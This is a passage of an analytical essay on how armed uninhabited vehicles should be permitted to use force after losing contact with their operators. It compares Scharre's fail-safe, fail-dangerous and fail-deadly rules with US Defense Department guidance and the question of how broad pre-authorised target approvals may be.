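# Fail-safe, fail-dangerous and fail-deadly: rules of engagement for armed uninhabited vehicles that lose contact with their operators

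## What happens when an armed uninhabited vehicle loses contact with its operators?

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, ship, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. People steer some remotely, others run mostly on their own software, and many combine the two. Armed forces have put weapons on some, usually on the understanding that a remote operator will choose the target and give the order to fire, which requires a working communications link. When the link fails, the vehicle is still moving and armed, and what it does next depends on its earlier instructions.

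Some of those instructions cover movement, and aircrews and engineers have worked them out in great detail. Others cover the use of force. Scharre (2016) sorted the options for these into three rules in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which he wrote at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He called the rules fail-safe, fail-dangerous and fail-deadly. They differ in which targets the vehicle may attack and whether it may use lethal force to defend itself.

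### How the link works and why it fails

The link to an aircraft usually has two halves. A command link carries the operators' instructions, and a return link brings back video, position and the state of the engine and fuel. Close to the airfield, both halves can run directly between a ground antenna and the aircraft if nothing solid is in the way. Further out, they go by satellite. For the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft flown from the ground, the direct link typically reaches 70 nautical miles (130 km), according to *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the manual that US Air Force crews must follow.

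Link loss here means the loss of usable communication for any reason, and its simplest cause is distance. A radio signal weakens as it spreads, and the curve of the Earth eventually hides a low-flying aircraft from the antenna. Hills and buildings can block the signal at shorter range. Seawater absorbs most radio frequencies within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to come up to transmit or rely on sound, which is slow and carries little data. Other transmitters can interfere by accident, and CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link* advises crews of small aircraft to stay back from cell towers and power lines and to position the antenna carefully. An enemy can interfere deliberately by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the link's own frequency strongly enough to drown out the real signal at the receiver. A broken part or a frozen computer in the ground station can also cut the link,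 even when the radio path is clear.

The vehicle's software cannot distinguish between many of these causes, because it detects only that valid messages have stopped arriving. This is a problem because a commander might want a vehicle that has flown behind a hill to behave very differently from one under electronic attack.

Complete loss of contact is probably not the usual case. Links also drop out for a moment and return, which MQ-9 crews call a "link hit", or slow down until they can no longer carry video. Scharre argued that capable forces will still have some communication in contested areas, because they will have links that resist jamming, though with shorter range and less capacity for data. Such a link might be too slow for live video but still able to send one picture of a target to a person in a nearby aircraft and bring back a yes or a no. Scharre was making a forecast about well-equipped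 militaries before the heavy jamming of recent wars, and did not present it as a count of how links actually fail.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If the return link drops out but the command link survives, the crew's screens freeze, and they may assume that the aircraft has switched to its emergency route when it is still obeying the throttle setting they left on the console. "Lost contact" can therefore mean different things for the crew and the vehicle, and a rule about force has to be triggered by something the vehicle itself can detect.

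### What the vehicle does next

Planners settle the response before launch. Details vary a good deal between vehicles, but a typical sequence runs as follows.

1. Software on board measures the time since the last valid message. When that time passes a preset limit, the vehicle treats the link as lost.
2. The vehicle tries to restore contact, for instance by changing frequency or antenna, or by climbing clear of an obstacle.
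3. If contact does not come back, the vehicle carries out a stored plan: it circles at a chosen point, heads home or continues along its route, or does several of these in turn.
4. If contact is still missing when fuel or battery runs low, the vehicle ends the trip, ideally by landing and otherwise by coming down somewhere that the planners chose because few people are there.

The time limit in step 1 is a compromise. If it is very short, the vehicle abandons its task at every brief loss of signal, but if it is long, the vehicle continues to behave as though an operator were in contact when nobody is. This delay does little harm when an aircraft carries only cameras, but when a weapon fires unless a person stops it, nobody can stop it during the delay.

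On the MQ-9, the stored plan is called the "emergency mission" and consists of a route of waypoints. The US Air Force requires the crew to check its status at least once an hour and to revise the route for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace. On the way home from a distant working area, the pilot deletes each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, until the whole emergency route lies within direct radio range of the launch-and-recovery crew at the airfield. This is presumably so that an aircraft that loses its link at this stage will fly to a place where that crew can take it over, rather than turn back towards a waypoint far behind it.

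At or below 5,000 feet, crews must also stay at least 1 nautical mile from any terrain that comes within 1,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude. They must calculate that margin for the worst case, in which the aircraft has just lost its link and is turning by itself while the wind pushes it sideways. They must add room for the turn during tactical manoeuvring, but not on a planned point-to-point route with an up-to-date emergency mission, because an aircraft that loses its link there continues along the route.

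### Why weapons need a separate rule

All of these settings concern where the aircraft goes. The Air Force covers weapons in a different chapter of the manual, where the rules all depend on people. Crews must positively identify a target before releasing a weapon, and in wartime they must comply with the theatre's rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority that set when, against what and with how much force a unit may act. A crew carrying live weapons must also stay two switch positions away from release (the master arm switch and the trigger) until they intend to fire.

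When an MQ-9 loses its link, nobody can identify a target or move either switch. Under these procedures, it should therefore fly the emergency route without firing its missiles. This follows from a design that requires a person to act before anything fires. Once designers give the software the ability to choose targets, it no longer follows, and someone has to decide explicitly what the software may do alone.

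Even a momentary interruption can affect a vehicle's targeting equipment. During simulated attacks with the MQ-9's training laser, crews must watch the laser's status continuously, because a brief loss of link could switch it from training mode to the mode of the real laser designator. If they notice an interruption while the laser is on, they have to make it safe and restore the normal setting. The Air Force therefore relies on the crew to catch the change, which they cannot do if the link is lost completely.

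### Three modes of control

The effect of losing contact depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. Scharre distinguished three modes of control, and the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) has nearly the same three.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected. It may search, track and aim, but it waits for a person's approval before firing (the human is "in the loop"). The US counter-rocket system C-RAM worked this way when Scharre described it. Radars found and tracked the incoming round, and an operator confirmed each target before the gun fired. If such a weapon is on a remote vehicle and the link fails, it cannot receive new approvals. It could still attack targets that a person approved earlier, and the US Department of Defense counts advance approval of a set of targets as semi-autonomous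 operation.

A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without waiting for approval, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets itself, but no human can intervene in time.

The same weapon can be supervised or fully autonomous, depending on whether a human can watch it and intervene. Scharre compared this to a thermostat, which ordinarily runs fully autonomously while its owner is out of the house. If the owner can watch it and change the setting from a phone, it is supervised, at least while the owner is looking. If the phone loses its signal, the thermostat is fully autonomous again, though its software and task are the same.

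A supervised weapon fires unless someone intervenes. If it loses its link and nothing else changes, it keeps firing with nobody able to intervene, which by definition makes it a fully autonomous weapon. The only way to avoid this is to build the weapon to stop engaging when it loses contact. Hall, an analyst on the US Joint Staff, writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that a system's degree of autonomy may vary as it moves in and out of contact with its operators. On a bad link, the change could happen many times in an hour.

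Scharre and the Department of Defense define autonomy differently. Scharre considers a weapon fully autonomous when a human cannot see what is happening and step in. The Department defines its autonomous mode as one in which people have allowed the system to perform all its designed functions without further intervention. Under Scharre's definition, link loss can by itself make a weapon fully autonomous. Under the Department's, a supervised weapon that loses its link has left the supervised mode, but whether it has properly entered the autonomous mode depends on whether anyone gave permission beforehand. Scharre's definition is more useful for predicting what the weapon will do, while the Department's helps identify who should have decided whether to give that permission.

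Losing contact was a fairly remote worry for the supervised weapons in service in 2016. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had a supervised mode, all of them on ships, bases or ground vehicles with people aboard. The connections were wired, and an operator who lost control through the console could go and physically disable the weapon. A weapon on a vehicle hundreds of miles from its supervisor has neither safeguard.

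### Munitions and vehicles that come home

Many weapons have flown without a link to their operators for decades, and nobody drafts special rules of engagement for the moment a missile is launched. Scharre compared two weapons that home in on enemy radar emissions. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so the crew must fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looking for any radar of the right kind, and then dives into the one it finds. He classed the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous. Both are single-use, which helps explain the lack of special rules. Each launch is a separate human decision to use force, and one faulty round can hit at most one wrong target.

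Scharre imagined a radar-hunting aircraft, hypothetical when he wrote, that carries several missiles, stays up for 8 to 24 hours and returns to base. A semi-autonomous version would radio its operators for approval before striking each target. A fully autonomous version would strike without approval, and if its targeting went wrong, it could keep hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The two versions could share an airframe, a seeker and a targeting algorithm, and after losing contact they might differ only in one instruction, which determines whether the aircraft may strike without approval.

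A force can also send out a recoverable aircraft before anyone has decided to attack, for example to patrol a border during a tense week. Launching a Harpy, by contrast, is already an attack, because the Harpy does not come back. If the aircraft loses its link while on patrol, the rule for link loss may determine whether a machine fires the first shot. Most of the difficulties with these rules concern recoverable vehicles.

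### What US safety engineers found missing

The engineers who write safety guidance for American uninhabited systems wanted to prevent mishaps, including a weapon firing at the wrong thing. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* dates from 2007, and about a decade later a team from across the services was rewriting it. In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a briefing to a ground-robotics conference, Demmick and Fornoff (2018) named six critical gaps where they saw no meaningful safety guidance or policy, including "fail safe autonomy".

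*Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018), a fuller version of the same briefing, lists the hazards behind that label, including actual or suspected loss of data feed integrity, hacking by an enemy, and an autonomous system taking over functions that law or policy reserves for humans. Under another of the six headings, the team concluded that the existing guidance let autonomous systems take over any function and did nothing to ensure a human in the loop at any level.

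The engineers put loss of communications and enemy jamming on a separate list of typical safety concerns, and did not claim that the Pentagon had no guidance on lost communications. Hall had written in 2017 that other organisations in the Department and among its partners were addressing procedures for loss of communications, which suggests the work was unfinished. A feed with doubtful integrity is a related problem, in which the data still arrive but nobody can trust them. "Fail safe" also has a broader meaning in engineering than in Scharre's scheme, covering any design in which a fault leaves the system in a harmless condition.

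The US Department of Defense put loss of command and control and loss of communications at the top of the list of safety concerns in its revised guide of August 2021. Several of the guide's precepts concern what a vehicle may do alone. Autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised human has predefined. The vehicle should have an abort function, and after a safety-significant failure it should move to a preconfigured safe state. Weapons should fire only with the consent of a human, or of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified. The guide's definition of a control entity includes software, so a person can give consent well before the shot, by setting or verifying the criteria, and nobody need be in contact when the weapon fires.

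The 2018 briefings required that the operator "must" be able to abort the mission, but by the final text in 2021 this had softened to "should", "if appropriate and feasible". The later wording describes link loss more accurately, since no one can abort a vehicle they cannot reach, although some readers will see the change as backsliding.

For functions that no human can directly control or supervise, the Department recommended "deterministic checkpoints". These are simple, predictable programs, separate from the more sophisticated software they monitor, that keep an autonomous function within fixed limits of time, area and movement. Engineers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test a learning system. A checkpoint would be a natural way to stop an armed vehicle from searching for targets outside a set area or after a set time.

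Whether the vehicle may use force inside the box remains an open question. The Department defined a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the situation. It gave the example of armed weapons, which are unsafe in storage or transit but safe, "except to the enemy", while engaging a target. A vehicle that loses contact over hostile territory with its weapons armed could count as safe or unsafe under that definition, depending on what its commanders wanted from it. The precepts are also recommendations, and a programme may depart from them if it records its reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk.

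## What do the fail-safe, fail-dangerous and fail-deadly rules permit?

Scharre's three rules determine whether a vehicle that has lost its link may still use its weapons, a question the American safety guidance leaves open.

Suppose an air force sends an uninhabited aircraft with four missiles to destroy a radar. A commander has chosen this radar and approved the attack. On the way, the aircraft loses contact with its operators and cannot restore it. Its sensors then detect a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher that nobody had listed as a target. A minute later, the launcher's crew fire at the aircraft.

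The radar is a pre-authorised target because a human selected it before link loss. The launcher is an emergent target because the aircraft encountered it after link loss and no human has specifically approved an attack on it. All three rules let the aircraft destroy the radar, but they differ on the launcher and on whether the aircraft may shoot back.

### The three rules

| Rule | Permitted attack | Permitted self-defence | Mode of control after link loss |
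|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Pre-authorised targets only | Jamming and other non-lethal measures | Semi-autonomous for attack and self-defence |
| Fail-dangerous | Pre-authorised targets only | Limited, proportional lethal force | Semi-autonomous for attack, fully autonomous for self-defence |
| Fail-deadly | Pre-authorised and emergent targets | Lethal force | Fully autonomous for attack and self-defence |

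Under the fail-safe rule, the aircraft passes the launcher without attacking it. When the crew fire at the aircraft, it may jam the incoming missile's guidance or try to dodge, and if that fails, the air force loses the aircraft. Even then, it may not fire at the launcher, even if its software has identified the launcher correctly and it has missiles to spare. Scharre compared this rule to how homing missiles, torpedoes and cruise missiles already work. A person picks the target, and the weapon then goes there without further instructions.

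Under the fail-dangerous rule, the aircraft behaves the same way until the launcher's crew fire. It may then use limited, proportional lethal force to defend itself. Scharre said the purpose was to prevent the vehicle's destruction, so firing one missile at the launcher would presumably be allowed, but searching for the rest of the launcher's unit would not. He thought such a limited rule "might be warranted" even for militaries that never field fully autonomous weapons for attack.

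Under the fail-deadly rule, the aircraft may attack the launcher on sight, though planners could still instruct it to save its missiles for the radar. In this example, the practical difference from the fail-dangerous rule is that the aircraft does not have to wait for the crew to shoot first. It may end up destroying the same launcher under either rule, but under the fail-dangerous rule the crew can avoid this by holding their fire.

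Scharre uses the words "limited, proportional" in his definition of the fail-dangerous rule but not in his definition of the fail-deadly rule, where he writes just that the vehicle can use lethal force to defend itself. I don't think this omission is enough to conclude that the fail-deadly rule permits unlimited force.

 

Scharre assumed that militaries could use these weapons lawfully in at least some situations. The laws of war limit force under all three rules, but anyone who turned the fail-deadly definition into orders would still have to decide how much force the vehicle may use in self-defence.

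The fail-dangerous and fail-deadly rules can also give a vehicle more freedom than it had while in contact. If operators normally have to approve each target for the aircraft in the example, the fail-deadly rule lets it choose its own targets once the link is lost. A supervised weapon already chooses its own targets, so the rule only lets it continue without a supervisor.

### What "fail" and "semi-autonomous" mean here

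"Fail" in these names refers to the communications link, so the rules set out what the vehicle may do when the link has failed but everything else still works. A faulty sensor could still cause an aircraft under the fail-safe rule to hit the wrong building, and an aircraft under the fail-deadly rule could attack the launcher exactly as its commanders wished. Scharre treated malfunction as a separate question, and urged militaries to consider both the value of each rule if the autonomy works and the consequences if it malfunctions or an enemy hacks it.

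The aircraft's attack on the radar counts as semi-autonomous because a commander approved it in advance, but some definitions of autonomous weapons are broader. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that one broad definition, versions of which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use, would include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and some anti-armour weapons. Under that definition, even a vehicle following the fail-safe rule might count as an autonomous weapon when it attacks the radar.

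The label "semi-autonomous" also covers only the use of weapons. If the aircraft starts jamming an incoming missile after losing contact with its operator, its software has made that decision alone. Scharre still classed defence under the fail-safe rule as semi-autonomous, presumably because the vehicle does not select anything to destroy.

### Where the names come from

A dead man's switch, which acts when the operator lets go or collapses, is a common way to make a machine fail-safe in the engineers' sense. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a lawnmower that shuts off when the user releases the handle.

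The US Air Force applied the same idea to nuclear bombers during the Cold War. Crews would fly to a "fail-safe point" and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue, so they would also turn back if the radio failed.

"Fail-deadly" comes from nuclear strategy, where it is a deliberate contrast to "fail-safe". A fail-deadly arrangement is meant to deter an attack by making retaliation possible, or even automatic, after the attack has killed or cut off the people who would normally order a response. British "letters of last resort" serve a similar purpose by giving submarine commanders instructions in case they lose contact with their government.

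The Soviet Union built a more elaborate version called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Accounts of it differ, but in Scharre's telling it worked roughly as follows:

1. Soviet leaders would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they detected an explosion, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
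4. If it could, it would wait for somewhere between about fifteen minutes and an hour, to give the General Staff time to cancel the launch.
5. If no cancellation came, it would pass launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who could then order the missiles to launch.

Perimeter differs from Scharre's fail-deadly rule for vehicles in at least two ways. Perimeter required evidence of a nuclear attack as well as silence from the high command, while Scharre's rule takes effect on link loss alone, which a hill or a frozen computer might cause. Perimeter also left the final decision to a person, even if only whoever was on duty, whereas a vehicle under the fail-deadly rule selects and attacks the launcher without human involvement.

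### What happened to the scheme after 2016

In *Army of None*, Scharre returned to the same three cases for vehicles that cannot reach their operators: striking targets that humans had approved in advance, shooting back in self-defence, and hunting for new targets. He did not use the three names in that discussion. He used "fail-deadly" for Perimeter, and "Failing Deadly" as the title of a chapter on accidents with autonomous weapons more generally.

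In slides from October 2018, Scharre (2018) asked, "Does the system fail-safe or fail-deadly?" The question appears under a heading about what happens when a system fails, which covers much more than lost communications. It also includes no middle option for a vehicle that may defend itself but not seek out targets.

Other authors do not seem to have adopted the three-way scheme, though people still write about the underlying problem. A collection from the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, includes an article by Matthew Corbett on controlling uninhabited systems when communications are poor. Its title uses a different military idea, "Commander's Intent for Machines". Commander's intent is a short statement of what a commander wants to achieve, which subordinates can use to adapt when the plan no longer fits.

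Armed forces may well use rules like Scharre's under other names. Outsiders would find this hard to establish because, as Scharre noted, militaries seem unlikely to disclose the specific rules of engagement their robotic systems follow.

### Halting every attack is a stricter rule

Scharre used "fail-safe" in two senses. He called a supervised weapon that loses contact fail-safe if it halts all engagements and fail-deadly if it continues them. On the next page, he defined a fail-safe rule for uninhabited vehicles under which they still attack targets that humans have pre-authorised.

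In the radar example, an aircraft that halts all engagements leaves the radar standing and flies home with all four missiles, while one that follows the fail-safe rule destroys the radar. Halting is a fourth rule, stricter than the other three, because it cancels approvals that commanders gave before link loss. It is also closer to what "fail-safe" meant for Cold War bombers, which had assigned targets but turned back unless they received a further order.

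The two senses coincide when a vehicle has no pre-authorised targets. Nobody can list in advance the particular rockets a defensive gun will shoot down, so if the gun may fire only at listed targets, it must stop firing. The same goes for an aircraft on border patrol with no orders to attack. Once a vehicle has listed targets, the distinction matters more as the list gets longer or its descriptions get looser.

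Scharre also described a human operator as a "fail-safe", who can stop a weapon when it malfunctions or when circumstances change. His example is from the air campaign over Kosovo in April 1999, when an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where they expected to find a Serbian radar. An officer in the aircraft steered it using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

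Losing the link removes this kind of fail-safe. If the commander in the radar example had approved the wrong coordinates, an aircraft following the fail-safe rule might attack whatever was there unless its own software detected the problem, whereas an aircraft that halted all engagements would not attack.

The order "fail-safe on link loss" is therefore ambiguous on its own. A safety engineer could reasonably take it to mean that the vehicle must not fire, while a mission planner who had read Scharre's definitions would expect the strike on the radar to go ahead.

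### The missing combination

Each rule combines one of two choices about attack with one of two choices about self-defence. Scharre named three of the four possible combinations.

| | Non-lethal self-defence only | Lethal self-defence permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **May attack pre-authorised targets only** | Fail-safe | Fail-dangerous |
| **May also attack emergent targets** | No name | Fail-deadly |

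A vehicle in the unnamed box may look for new targets but may not use lethal force to protect itself. Scharre did not explain why he left this box out. One possible reason is that the ban on lethal self-defence would often make no difference. In the radar example, the aircraft could attack the launcher as an emergent target whether or not the launcher's crew had fired.

The ban on lethal self-defence would matter if the attacker were something the aircraft was not otherwise permitted to attack. Suppose the aircraft may attack only emergent missile launchers, and somebody shoots at it with a rifle from a farmhouse. The ban would stop the aircraft from shooting back at the farmhouse, so it could only move away or use other non-lethal measures.

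A military could sensibly want this because software might recognise a missile launcher fairly reliably, yet be unable to tell who fired from the farmhouse or who else is inside. A commander might therefore trust it to attack certain kinds of military equipment but not to decide when to shoot at people. Scharre doubted that fully autonomous weapons targeting people had much military use.

The Harpy comes close to fitting the unnamed box because it chooses which radars to attack and has no separate weapon to defend itself. A reusable aircraft could follow the same pattern if it carried several anti-radar missiles and only a jammer for protection.

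Adding the option to attack nothing would bring the total to six combinations. This option gives the halting rule when combined with non-lethal self-defence. Combined with lethal self-defence, it gives a vehicle that abandons its mission but shoots back if fired at. In the radar example, such an aircraft would spare the radar its commander had approved for attack, but might destroy the launcher, which no one had approved as a target.

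## Which targets count as approved before contact is lost?

The fail-safe and fail-dangerous rules both let a vehicle attack pre-authorised targets after link loss, so each is only as strict as the approvals given beforehand. The radar in the earlier example was an easy case because it was one object in a known place and a commander had chosen it. Commanders also approve attacks on targets that move, are in groups or have not yet been seen. Broader approvals leave more of the choice of target to the vehicle.

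### From a point on the map to a class of objects

The narrowest approval is a set of fixed coordinates. A person picks the point and the weapon flies there without recognising anything, as a GPS-guided bomb does. The person can check beforehand what stands at the point and how close the nearest houses are. But the weapon hits the point whatever is there, which is how the F-15E crew over Kosovo nearly destroyed a church.

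An operator can also approve one particular vehicle by marking it on a screen, and software then tracks its image. Some munitions can continue the pursuit if the link drops. The approval then lasts as long as the software keeps tracking the vehicle. If the vehicle drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out the other side, the software has to determine whether they are the same without an operator to check.

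A wider approval covers a group, such as ten tanks on a certain road. The commander chooses the group, but the software decides which tank to hit first and perhaps which ones to leave. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, partly worked this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while software on the small aircraft could identify and prioritise targets and adjust the flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Parked aircraft suit this kind of approval because they are likely to be in the same place a few minutes later.

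The widest form of approval covers any object of a certain class within an area, for example "any tank in this valley". The commander chooses the description and the place, without anyone needing to have seen a tank there, and the vehicle detects whether anything matches.

### The American term "specific target group"

The US military draws the line between the last two forms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. The definition excludes a general class of targets and also a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

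"Those ten tanks on the river road" therefore qualifies, but "all tanks of that model" does not, even if only ten exist. Under this definition, an operator who approves only a model has not selected a target, so a weapon that finds and attacks a tank of that model is autonomous.

Just Security criticizes the Department for not saying how tightly bounded a group must be, and suggests that its examples "could" exclude very broad descriptions such as "any armored vehicle". The Department explicitly excludes general classes, but it sets no upper limit on the size of a group or the area it may cover. An enemy brigade is a particular, discrete group, and it may have hundreds of vehicles spread over many miles. A commander who names the brigade has not named a class or model, but leaves the uninhabited vehicle almost as much choice as an order to attack any armoured vehicle nearby would.

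The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### HARM and Harpy

Scharre's table compares the HARM missile, the Harpy loitering munition and the two versions of his hypothetical radar-hunting aircraft. The table below adds what a human has decided by the time each one attacks.

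| | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-use munition** | HARM: a human has decided to attack a particular known or likely radar | Harpy: a human has decided to attack radars of a certain kind somewhere in a wide area |
| **Recoverable aircraft (hypothetical)** | A human has approved each radar after the aircraft found it and sent back its details | A human has decided to attack radars in a wide area, possibly several in one flight |

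A crew about to fire a HARM at a radar can consider whether destroying it is worth the likely harm to people nearby. They may know, for instance, that it stands in the middle of a town, which the missile cannot take into account. The person who launches a Harpy has to make the same judgement on average, for radars across the whole search area. The Harpy may attack one of those radars even if it is next to a school.

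The semi-autonomous aircraft in the table avoids this problem by requesting its controllers' approval, possibly with an image of the target and its surroundings. If the link fails before the controllers answer, the newly found radar is still an emergent target. Under the fail-safe rule, the aircraft must not attack it but may attack any radar the controllers approved earlier in the flight.

Whether HARM counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the crew use it. The missile homes in on a radar that its seeker can detect, but it cannot identify that radar as the one the crew chose, so they have to fire it in such a way that it finds the right one. Engineers call the region in which a seeker can detect a target its "acquisition basket". The U.S. Department of Defense counts homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the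 probability" that the basket contains only selected targets when the seeker switches on.

So even a standard guided missile can carry out a human choice only with some probability. HARM's short flight and narrow view make it unlikely that a second radar will appear in the basket. Harpy can search for over 30 times as long, and across a much larger area. The Department gives no figure for how high the probability must be, and it could still be low after a crew had done everything possible to maximise it.

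Approvals that look very different on paper can be compared by estimating how many objects matching the description the vehicle might meet that the commander did not have in mind. For a well-aimed HARM the number is close to zero, while for a Harpy it could be every radar of the right kind that the planners did not already know about. This comparison also explains why the formal line between approving a class and approving a particular target can seem arbitrary. "Any warship in this bay" names a class, but if surveillance has just shown a single warship in the bay and nothing can enter unseen, the order identifies one ship as reliably as a photograph would.

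### Ten tanks, twenty minutes later

An approval can become outdated when the target moves. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of small armed aircraft at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up to look for cover. The formation was a specific target group at launch, but it is much less clear that the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to that formation.

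Suppose the tanks can drive at 30 km/h, or half a kilometre a minute, and nobody knows which way they went. After *t* minutes, a tank could be anywhere within 0.5*t* kilometres of where it was last seen, so the area to search is π × (0.5*t*)² square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, from about 20 square kilometres after 5 minutes to about 314 after 20 minutes.

A larger area matters mainly because it contains more tanks that were never in the formation. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, and the surrounding country has on average one other tank of the same type per 20 square km. Suppose too that the swarm cannot tell the two groups apart and is equally likely to come across any tank. These invented figures illustrate how quickly the approval decays.

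| Minutes since the last sighting | Search radius | Search area | Other tanks expected | Chance that a tank found there was in the formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 km | 20 sq km | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 sq km | 4 | 72% |
| 20 | 10 km | 314 sq km | 16 | 39% |
| 60 | 30 km | 2,827 sq km | 141 | 7% |

On these assumptions, the odds fall to even after about 16 minutes, so in the 20-minute scenario the swarm is more likely to find some other tank than one of the ten the commander approved.

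The circle keeps growing during the search as well. At 20 minutes it is growing by about 31 square km a minute. A small aircraft that flies at 150 km/h and sees a strip of ground 2 km wide covers only 5 square km a minute, so it would take seven of them just to match that growth.

The circle is a worst case, because tanks cannot cross every river or climb every slope, and a crew looking for cover will probably stop at the first good wood. If the reconnaissance aircraft saw which way the tanks were heading, planners might rule out three quarters of the circle, which would bring the 20-minute figure back up to 72%. But the assumed density of one other tank per 20 square km may be far too low near a front line.

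The clock should start at the last reliable sighting, rather than at approval, launch or link loss, which can all come much later. If the commander approved the attack from a picture that was already 10 minutes old, the tanks could have driven 5 km by then. If the vehicle had the formation in view when the link failed and has tracked it ever since, the clock has not started. Even if the tanks have driven 10 km, the vehicle is still following the ones that the commander chose.

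When does searching stop being the execution of a human choice? It would be too strict to say that it stops whenever the vehicle would also attack an identical tank that had never been in the formation. By that test, the human has in practice chosen only a type and an area, and the search fails even after one minute. But HARM fails the same test, because it would home in on the wrong radar if one happened to be in its basket, and few people would conclude that the crew had not chosen the target.

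It seems more sensible to treat this as a matter of degree and have the commander set the threshold. In this example, a commander who wants to be 90% sure that any tank attacked is one of the ten would have to stop the search after a little over 5 minutes. By 20 minutes it is hard to say that the swarm is still carrying out the original decision, because most of the tanks it could attack are ones that nobody chose. Just Security takes a similar view, that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the approval even if the swarm stays within its assigned area. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would also be unclear how to hold the commander who approved the original targets responsible.

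In open war, the commander may not mind if the swarm hits an enemy tank other than the one approved. That would be a reason to authorise attacks on emergent targets explicitly, but it does not make the other tank pre-authorised. A different tank might also belong to a friendly unit with the same equipment.

### Can a broad approval turn a fail-safe rule into a fail-deadly one?

Suppose the aircraft in the earlier example, which loses contact on its way to destroy a radar, had orders to destroy any air-defence equipment within 50 km of the radar's position, an area of nearly 8,000 square km. The approval would then cover the mobile missile launcher it meets on the way, although nobody knew the launcher was there. The aircraft could attack the launcher on sight, as it could under the fail-deadly rule, so the ban on lethal self-defence makes little difference here. Its operators could still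 report that it was following a fail-safe rule, since it attacked only what they had approved in advance.

This is a serious objection to any version of the rule that leaves "pre-authorised" undefined. Scharre gave some guidance by treating attacks as semi-autonomous when they are on fixed targets that humans authorised beforehand or specific individuals whom humans selected. Both are particular things or people, unlike the Harpy's targets. He did not say where a scattered formation belongs. If we add the American exclusion of classes and types, the order to attack any air-defence equipment is clearly not a pre-authorisation, and an aircraft that follows it after losing its link is operating under a fail-deadly rule.

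In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) makes the best case for broad approvals. His office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, and he argues that an informed human decision before the use of force is what matters. One of his examples is a future air-to-air missile that is fired where communications do not work, switches on its seeker, looks for a target by computer vision and cannot be called back. In what he calls a harder case, a commander authorises an uninhabited aircraft to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The aircraft would launch missiles at bombers as it identified them, and the commander who sent it would be accountable.

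This is a good answer to the charge that nobody is responsible for such an attack, but it does not settle who chose the target. Scharre also held that whoever launches a Harpy must make sure the attack is lawful, yet he classed the weapon as fully autonomous. A commander can be fully responsible for the loss of a bomber they never knew existed. Horowitz does not claim otherwise, since he offers these as examples of autonomous weapons under human judgement rather than as semi-autonomous ones.

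A commander who approves a broad class of targets knows less about each one, and how much that matters depends on the setting. Over open ocean in wartime, a commander who has approved "enemy bombers" may have little more to learn about each one, because few other objects look like a bomber and nobody lives underneath. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine working well on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he considers ships and aircraft far more plausible targets than individual people. On land, a commander who has approved tanks as targets would not know whether a particular tank was parked in a village.

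A military may therefore have good reasons to approve a whole class, but doing so means choosing the fail-deadly rule, and it should weigh the risks accordingly. Outsiders will struggle to check which rule it has chosen, because the breadth of an approval is set in orders and software settings and may leave no trace on the vehicle. In the Libyan civil war, government forces reportedly used the Turkish Kargu-2, without a data connection to its operators, against supply convoys and retreating troops. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. Knowing whether a person had selected those convoys beforehand would help greatly to settle the dispute, but investigators could not learn this from the hardware alone.

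### What limits can do

People who favour broad approvals usually offer limits in return, which reduce harm in different ways. The vehicle may attack only inside a certain area, only for a certain time, or only certain types of target.

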